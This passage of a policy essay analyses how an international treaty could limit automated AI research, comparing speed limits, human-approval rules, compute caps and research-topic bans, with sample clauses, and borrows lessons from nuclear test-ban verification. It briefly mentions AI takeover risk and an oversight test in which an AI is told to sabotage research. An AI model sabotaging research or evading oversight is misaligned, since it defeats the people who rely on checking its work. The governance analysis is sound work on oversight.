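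A list of forbidden steps can also fail. In a comment on the essay, one reader gave the example of the US ban on assault weapons, which based much of its description of the forbidden guns on their appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Similarly, a laboratory could avoid every research practice on a treaty's list and still move five times as fast, which a multiplier would reveal.

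The defence fails on one point, because nobody knows beforehand whether an experiment will push a company's pace above 2. By contrast, an engineer knows roughly how far a missile will fly before anyone launches it, and a manager knows whether an experiment has been approved. The lawyer wants strict liability, which punishes a breach regardless of intent. Under a multiplier, it would punish companies for something they could not foresee, and their safest response would be to measure as little as possible. A multiplier therefore works better as a trigger for review than as a prohibition. For example, an outside estimate above 2 could oblige the parties to require approval for smaller experiments than before.

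### Forbidding an unaided successor

Many people mean this limit when they talk about banning recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wants speed limits that would prevent its "full" form.

A ban on AI systems building their successors unaided is attractive because governments could agree to it immediately. No system has done this, so no company would have to give anything up. The ban is also simple enough to explain to a parliament.

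But this limit would take effect very late in the process of automation. A laboratory that had automated every step but kept one person in the process would comply, and could remove that person in an afternoon. The word "successor" is also becoming harder to apply, because a company could update a model a little every day and never produce a new one.

The best reply is for a treaty to list what people must do in every frontier run, such as choosing the training data, approving the recipe and deciding whether to launch, rather than forbid runs in which people do nothing. Small updates would count towards one total, so that a developer could not avoid the rule by making small changes every day for a year. Like the Beijing wording, the rule would require human approval for the largest uses of compute, but it would also specify which decisions people must make.

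### Limiting compute and research topics instead

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not name a degree of automation. It would prohibit the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification.

The draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so if the agreement came in time, there would be no automated research to regulate. It would also let people keep using existing models.

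Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute because better algorithms weaken a compute cap. As algorithms improved, monitors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, until ordinary consumer computers were enough to produce dangerous AI. A sudden invention could weaken the cap without warning, and a different approach to AI might need far less compute.

The related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would restrict five categories of research: better methods for frontier models, training spread over many locations or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The agency that classifies the research could change the categories as conditions changed. The treaty would prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

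Topic restrictions have a major advantage over limits on automation because inspectors would not need to know whether a person or an AI had done the research. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

The categories are less precise than they look. Research on frontier methods is restricted if it "would improve" a model's capabilities or efficiency, which nobody knows until after the experiment. The lawyer's complaint about outcomes applies here too, on a smaller scale. The category also includes more efficient use of AI, so it could cover an engineer who makes an existing model cheaper to run. The agency could exempt such work, but then both governments would have to trust its decisions. The ban on publishing might also be challenged in American courts.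 The treaty's website cites a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb. The US government dropped that case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law that makes such information secret violates free speech.

Automated research could also make restrictions on research topics harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect these restrictions to be enforceable partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to break them. Governments could keep track of those people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. If AI agents can do the research, somebody without those skills could direct it, and the agents are unlikely to become whistleblowers. Topic restrictions therefore work best while AI research still depends on skilled people, and a treaty that relies on these restrictions may also need to limit automation.

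### Duties that begin at a threshold

A treaty could impose duties instead of a ban when AI reaches a given level. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, attaches duties to two thresholds.

| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic abilities |
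| Definition | Going without AI agents would cost the laboratory more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Agents could reach those abilities quickly, for example within a year, with a handful of generally skilled people and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run |
| Duties | Understand the safety-critical details of training and testing; detect serious misuse of compute by internal agents | Tell the home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks; secure critical software against theft by people or AI |

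Threshold One is also a hypothetical comparison, but it can be expressed as a number. If people produce u times as much with AI as without it, they would lose a share 1 − 1/u of their output without the AI. Laying off half of the staff would reduce output by about half, so the two losses are equal at an uplift of 2. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.5, so losing AI would have reduced output by 60 percent. At 1.6, the low end of the plausible range, the loss would have been 38 percent. Anthropic had therefore probably passed Threshold One by the middle of 2026, and the first two duties were already due. Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

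The thresholds can be this loose because they bind nobody and trigger nothing automatically. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". They propose no measure for Threshold Two, because developers may not be able to tell whether fast progress will continue. A binding duty would need a sharper threshold, though not as sharp as a ban would need, since a company that starts complying too early loses only some effort.

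Some governments have begun to impose binding duties. LawAI explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. The law sets no criteria for the assessment and does not require developers to submit the evidence behind it. An Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028.

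Duties do not stop the automation, however. Supporters of duties believe that people can understand and secure automated research well enough for it to continue. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because nobody knows how to align a very capable AI with human values, and researchers can rarely explain why even a present-day model made a particular choice. Clymer and colleagues' first duty requires an understanding of how developers train and test a system. That is easier than understanding the system itself, but it may not be enough to make the system safe.

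The two approaches can be combined. Scher and colleagues propose implementing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Negotiators could likewise impose duties on automated engineering, which is already common, and prohibit only a higher level of automation.

### Levels that AI has already passed

By the end of 2026, AI had passed the levels of coding assistance and automated engineering, and perhaps the level of doubling the pace of progress. A limit at any of these levels would require companies to give up something they already do.

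Governments have reversed established practices before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic mentions as an example of successful verification, made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy missiles they already had. But a company can secretly copy a model's weights before deleting them. Some capable models are also open-weight, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Anybody can download and keep these models, so no treaty could recall every copy.

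Governments can restrict a model without destroying it. In the summer of 2026, the United States used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for some weeks. A treaty that barred laboratories from using such models for AI research would need far closer inspection, inside the companies.

A cap on future training avoids this conflict but lets existing models continue doing AI research. If they doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 729-fold in three years, instead of 27-fold on the old trend. The cap's safety margin would run out in half the time. The doubling might not last, since a cap could leave laboratories with fewer chips for experiments, but negotiators could not count on that.

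Negotiators could instead freeze the level of automation where it stands. Companies could keep using the models they had on a given date for AI research, but not later ones. This would extend Anthropic's 14-day wait indefinitely. Nobody would have to go back to writing code by hand, and inspectors could check which model each agent was running. But the frozen models would still speed up research, and better software around them would make them more useful, so a freeze would slow the loop without stopping it. Amodei regards stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and proposing a freeze would test whether companies would accept a weaker limit.

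The table compares the seven candidates. It shows the speed limit at both 2 and 5, and separates compute caps from restrictions on research topics because the two have different weaknesses.

| Limit | Would rivals read it the same way? | Can inspectors see it? | Does it leave time to act? | Had AI or companies passed it by the end of 2026? | Is it hard to evade? | Does it spare harmless work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
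| No coding assistance | Yes | Partly: private use leaves no trace | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No fully automated engineering | No: "fully" is open to dispute | Partly | Yes | Largely | No: a nominal engineer is enough | No |
| No AI-run experiments without approval of each use of compute | Yes, if the treaty defines approval | Yes, from compute and approval records | Probably | Only in small projects | Partly: approval can become a formality | Yes, above a minimum size |
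| No AI-set research direction | Partly | Partly: budgets leave records, influence does not | Little | No | No: people can adopt an AI's list | Yes |
| No progress above 2 times the pace without AI | No: baselines differ | Only months later | Some | Possibly | Partly: companies hold the data | Mostly |
| No progress above 5 times the pace without AI | No: baselines differ | Only months later | Little | No | Partly: companies hold the data | Mostly |
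| No successor built by AI unaided | Partly: "unaided" and "successor" are unclear | Yes, with complete logs | Very little | No | No: one human step is enough | Yes |
| No training run above a compute cap | Yes | Yes | Less, because capable models already exist | Yes, under Scher and colleagues' cap | Partly: better algorithms weaken it | Mostly |
| No research on listed topics | Only if both trust the agency | Partly, by checking for unapproved methods | Yes | Yes: it is the laboratories' ordinary work | Partly, and less so once AI replaces skilled people | No |

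## Writing a limit that inspectors can apply

Once negotiators have chosen a level of automation, they still have to write a clause that a developer can follow and an inspector can check. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1974, when they agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. According to Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the two delegations had to agree on the text first and leave a blank for the number, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev would settle at their summit. They could do this because both sides already knew the number would measure yield. If negotiators left a blank in "AI may not make research more than __ times as fast", they would also leave the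 unit and the baseline undecided.

Each country estimated the other's yields from the seismic signals of its tests. The strength of a signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb, so the treaty required both sides to exchange data on the geology of their test sites. They also had to exchange the yields of some tests, so that each could match known explosions to recorded signals. As a rule of thumb, seismic magnitude rises by about three quarters of a unit for each tenfold increase in yield. An error of 0.3 in magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 375.

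Such errors contributed to a long dispute. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, accused the Soviet Union of violating the limit. Sceptics replied that the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried seismic signals better than the rock under Nevada, so the same signal strength meant a smaller explosion in Kazakhstan.

A government could not be sure of its own yields in advance. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that physicists expect to yield 145 kilotons but that turns out to be more powerful. After the Soviet Union raised the problem, it and the United States agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the United States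 promised to review every such breach for signs of a deliberate pattern.

Both countries said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but they ratified the treaty only after agreeing on better verification in June 1990. It entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after the summit. The new protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of the limit, so inspectors would already be at the site if a large test exceeded its planned yield. Above 50 kilotons, it also provided for hydrodynamic measurement, in which instruments near the explosion track how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock.

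A complete test ban is simpler, because any nuclear explosion is a breach and nobody has to estimate its size. But inspectors then have to detect very small explosions. Talks on a complete ban began in 1958 and failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification that the United States and Britain wanted.

A limit on the speed of AI progress resembles the 150-kiloton threshold for nuclear tests. A rule that a person must approve every large experiment is closer to a complete test ban, because a single large experiment without approval is a breach, whatever it achieves.

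### The gap between alarm and proof

Suppose a treaty forbade developers to improve their models more than 3 times as fast as in an agreed past period. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The top of the interval is 1.47 times the estimate, and the estimate is 1.27 times the bottom. If later measurements have errors of the same proportions, two numbers matter besides the limit itself:

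alarm point = limit ÷ 1.47 = 3 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 2.0

proof point = limit × 1.27 = 3 × 1.27 ≈ 3.8

At an estimate of 2.0, the true speed could already be at the limit of 3, so a cautious government would raise the alarm. The whole interval is above the limit only when the estimate reaches 3.8. Between those two estimates, one government can accuse a developer of a breach and the other can deny it, and neither can show that it is right.

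| Limit | Alarm point | Proof point |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 2.5x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 3.8x |
| 5x | 3.4x | 6.3x |

Anthropic's figure of 1.9 would already be in the disputed zone for a limit of 2. The zone widens if inspectors disagree about method. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. Errors of that size would leave the alarm point for a limit of 3 at about 2.0 but raise the proof point to 5.2.

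The treaty therefore has to settle which side uncertainty counts against. If only a proved breach has consequences, a developer gains by making its data hard to interpret, because a wider range of uncertainty raises the proof point. Starting some duties at the alarm point gives the developer a reason to provide clear data, because a narrower range delays the alarm.

### A sample clause on speed

The clause below is an illustration, and negotiators would have to settle its figures.

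1. No developer shall improve its models more than three times as fast as the baseline pace, which is 15 points a year on the index in Annex 1.
2. Every three months, inspectors shall estimate each developer's pace over the previous twelve months from all the models it has trained, released or not, and report the estimate and its 95 percent range to both Parties.
3. If the top of the range exceeds three times the baseline, the developer shall use no more than 15 percent of its compute for research on more capable models until the top of the range falls below that level.
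4. If the bottom of the range exceeds three times the baseline, the developer is in breach.
5. One slight, unintended breach in any two years shall lead to consultations, not penalties.

The baseline is a fixed number so that nobody can argue for a different period after seeing the scores. Fifteen points is close to Anthropic's pace on its own index before late 2025, but a real treaty would need an index that no company controls. The top of METR's range for Anthropic was 2.8, so the company would have been just below the alarm level in November 2026.

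The 15 percent figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* by Larsen and Dean (2026), who work with the AI Futures Project. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 percent to 19 percent and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) by about a year, and they think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The US think tank IFP also proposes shifting resources, such as compute and talent, into applications once automated research crosses a threshold. Neither proposal requires proof that the developer has done anything wrong, so both suit a duty that begins in the disputed zone.

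The sample clause counts progress from every cause. A clause that counted only AI's contribution would be fairer to a developer that sped up by buying more chips, but inspectors would have to separate the causes. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If progress is twice as fast as before, METR's share means that AI has made it 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, while a 50 percent share means 1.33 times. The two analyses have the same starting point, but they differ by a quarter on the number that the clause would have to measure.

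A developer could also keep its score down on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem weaker than it was. An index of many tests is harder to manipulate than one measure, but a company that knows which tests count could still neglect them, so inspectors would need to keep some tests secret.

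### A sample clause on approval

A second illustration sets the limit at experiments without human approval.

1. No computation of 10^23 FLOP or more for AI research shall start until a named person has approved it.
2. Before approving it, that person shall record what the computation tests, what data and method it uses, and what result would change the plan, without help from the AI system that proposed it.
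3. Each approval shall cover one computation, and no person shall approve more than two a day.
4. Computations that serve the same goal within 30 days shall count as one computation, whichever companies run them.
5. Smaller computations that AI systems start without approval shall together use no more than 5 percent of a developer's research compute.
6. Developers shall log all their compute. A computation of 10^23 FLOP or more that is missing from the log shall count as unapproved.

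The clause applies to every large computation, regardless of who starts it, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a person or an AI agent was in charge.

The minimum size depends on how much time approvers have. Suppose a laboratory runs experiments on 200,000 H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chip. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and at a reasonable working speed of 40 percent of that, the laboratory performs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If it has 50 qualified approvers who spend half a day on each request, they can handle 100 requests a day. With a minimum size of 7 × 10^22 FLOP, 100 requests would cover all the compute even if every experiment were as small as the rule allows. The clause rounds this up to 10^23, which would occupy 1,000 chips for almost three days. A smaller minimum would require more approvers or less time on each request.

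The 5 percent allowance lets agents tune small models without asking permission. At this laboratory, it is 10,000 chips, enough for 6,000 attempts a day at 40 chip-hours each, the amount TasteVal gives each participant. Negotiators worried about many small experiments would have to lower the allowance or set it as a fixed number of chips.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is simpler than either sample, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Governments could still disagree about which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability.

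*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, under which a laboratory may use only models that have reached a certain age for research, from a freeze, under which it may never use models above a chosen ability. It concludes that a cap on research compute is about as good as a lag or slightly better, and that a combination would be best. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and that a wait of 14 days would delay it by about 2 weeks. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of fast progress. The year that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap is also a rough estimate, but the comparison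 suggests that a waiting period, the easiest clause to check, is a weak one.

### What inspectors would look at

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how automated AI research is and how well people oversee it. They designed the measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track, rather than for enforcing a treaty, but several would give inspectors evidence for applying the two sample clauses.

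| Measure | Use under the speed clause | Use under the approval clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How compute is divided among activities | Checks the 15 percent limit after an alarm | Checks the 5 percent allowance for agents | Companies sort their work into different categories |
| How staff spend their time | Shows people moving from research to supervising AI | Shows whether approvers spend hours or minutes on a request | Software cannot record thinking away from the screen |
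| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Helps explain a sudden speed-up | Shows how often approvers adopt AI's advice unchanged | Staff may play down AI's role |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Little | Shows whether an agent's account could start a large job | Practice may differ from the written list |
| Compute's share of research spending (capital share) | Supports other signs that AI is replacing staff | Little | It also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
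| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Gives a second estimate of progress, independent of the index | None | It does not show the best score that a model can reach |

Capital share is the easiest measure to collect, because companies already keep the accounts. A laboratory that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80 percent. If chip prices rose by half and nothing else changed, it would spend $12 billion on compute and its share would rise to 86 percent, although AI had taken over no more of the work. Inspectors can therefore use the measure to decide when to inspect, but not to prove a breach.

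Evidence about decisions is harder to get. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to existing procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run, to ask whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. An inspector could compare the answers with time records. If 50 approvers handle 100 requests a day and spend a total of 40 hours on them, each request gets an average of 24 minutes, not the four hours the clause assumes.

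These measures mostly describe automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could miss the most important change. If people still do one essential step, such as choosing the direction of research, handing that step to AI might barely alter the division of compute or staff time but greatly speed up progress. Inspectors would detect this better from permissions and approvals, because somebody has to authorize an agent to start a large job. Companies may also understate automation because they fear government intervention, so inspectors would have to collect some of the data themselves. Much of the data is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, but in a treaty between rivals, the other government would want to see those reports too.

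### How a party could cheat

A company could split its work among several firms. If ten firms each ran 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same question, they would use nearly 10^24 FLOP, though none would need approval for its own share. The fourth paragraph of the approval clause requires their work to be counted together, but an inspector at one firm cannot see the others' logs. The treaty body would have to pool logs from every firm and country and look for shared owners, staff and code. Firms could also disguise the arrangement as ordinary trade by recording one as the other's customer. The speed clause has a similar gap because a company could move its best model to a new firm with no earlier scores. Treating firms under common control as one developer would partly close this gap.

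A company could also cheat by having people approve experiments without judging them. Records of an approver's time help, but an approver can leave a file open for four hours without reading it. Chan and colleagues describe a better test, in which evaluators instruct an AI system to sabotage research and count how often the company's oversight catches it. Inspectors could adapt this by adding 20 flawed experiments to the approval queue. If approvers let 18 through, their signatures are weak evidence of review. Inspectors could also ask an approver to explain last month's experiments without help. Both tests need a stated pass mark, or a poor result would lead to a dispute over whether the company had failed.

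A developer could evade either clause by using undeclared compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, even a waiting period that never mentions chips, needs verified records of compute, because a developer can always do forbidden work on unmonitored machines. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, user, chip type, model and data, and that an independent auditor check the log. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version, but think that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

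An error of that size matters far more for a strict compute cap than for a limit on the share of compute used for research. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company allowed to use 15 percent for research could secretly use 21 percent, which is a serious but bounded breach. A company with a million H100-class chips could also hide 60,000 of them. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, more than enough for a secret training run far above any strict compute cap.

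Evidence about people can reveal what the logs omit. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow international staff to interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the agreement by Scher and colleagues adds protected channels for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Governments would have five days to answer an inquiry. These powers are intrusive, but inspectors would need them less often to enforce a clause about human approval than a ban on research topics, because most of the evidence for the approval clause is in the compute records.

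### From a level of automation to a compute cap

A treaty that uses a level of automation only to set a compute cap avoids most of these inspections, but it needs a defensible number. The calculation starts with the smallest training run known to have produced a model at the chosen level. Better methods will later produce the same ability with less compute, so negotiators divide by the expected gains and then by a safety margin:

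cap = starting compute ÷ (yearly efficiency gain^years × safety margin)

Suppose the smallest model with the restricted ability took 10^27 FLOP to train, efficiency improves threefold a year, and the cap has to last five years. That is a 243-fold gain (3^5), so the same ability would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end. A safety margin of 10 lowers the cap to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That margin would cover one surprise as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, but would leave little room for an error in the starting figure.

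The starting figure is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the compute used to train its models. Outside estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are around 10^27 FLOP. A cap meant to prevent automated experimentation would have to start lower, because Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, has already done it in one project. For a level that no model has reached, negotiators could start from the largest training run known to have fallen short. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP cannot direct its own research, a cap that keeps later models below its ability should prevent them from doing so too.

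The yearly gain matters even more because it compounds. The table keeps the starting figure of 10^27 and varies the yearly gain, using the threefold trend, Anson Ho's tenfold estimate and both ends of his range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after five years | Cap with a margin of 10 | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 6.3 |
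| 10-fold | 10^22 | 10^21 | 3 |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 | 1.8 |

The last row is absurd, because a single H100 could do 3 × 10^18 operations in under an hour. But it shows that no fixed cap could last five years if gains were that fast. Gains would probably be slower under a cap, since Ho thinks many of them come from enlarging training runs, though automated research on existing models could speed them up again.

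A shorter period reduces the guesswork. With the threefold trend and a margin of 10, the cap could start at 3 × 10^25 in the first year and fall threefold every year, reaching 4 × 10^23 in the fifth. The cap should fall automatically unless both governments agree to stop it. If each reduction needed a new agreement, either government could keep an outdated cap in force by refusing.

### MIRI's numbers

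Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not exceed 10^24. The agreement would also ban post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, if it uses more than 10^23 FLOP. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, so the agreement would forbid new runs even a tenth as large.

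The ban at 10^24 is four times stricter than the threefold example without its safety margin, but less strict than the example with a margin of 10. If methods improved threefold a year, a developer could match the ability of today's 10^27 model without exceeding the ban after about six years. If they improved tenfold a year, it would take three. MIRI would have a technical body lower the limits as methods improved, and the body's head could make emergency changes for up to thirty days. But the United States and China could each veto lasting changes, so an automatic reduction would help.

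Article IV of the book's draft treaty uses the same three numbers and sets rules for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Before starting, a developer would submit its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the inspectors did not reply within 30 days, though they could extend the deadline. They could also request copies of the model during training and order a pause. MIRI's version is stricter because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site.

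Inspectors can apply these limits more easily than a limit on speed, because a developer can calculate a run's compute from the number of chips and the time before it begins. The limits are weakest for hardware outside the monitored sites. MIRI would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-class chips, about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so inspectors would depend largely on honest reporting to learn of small runs above that limit. The cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Fifty such clusters working together could do it in about two weeks, which is a good reason for the draft to restrict research on training spread over many locations.
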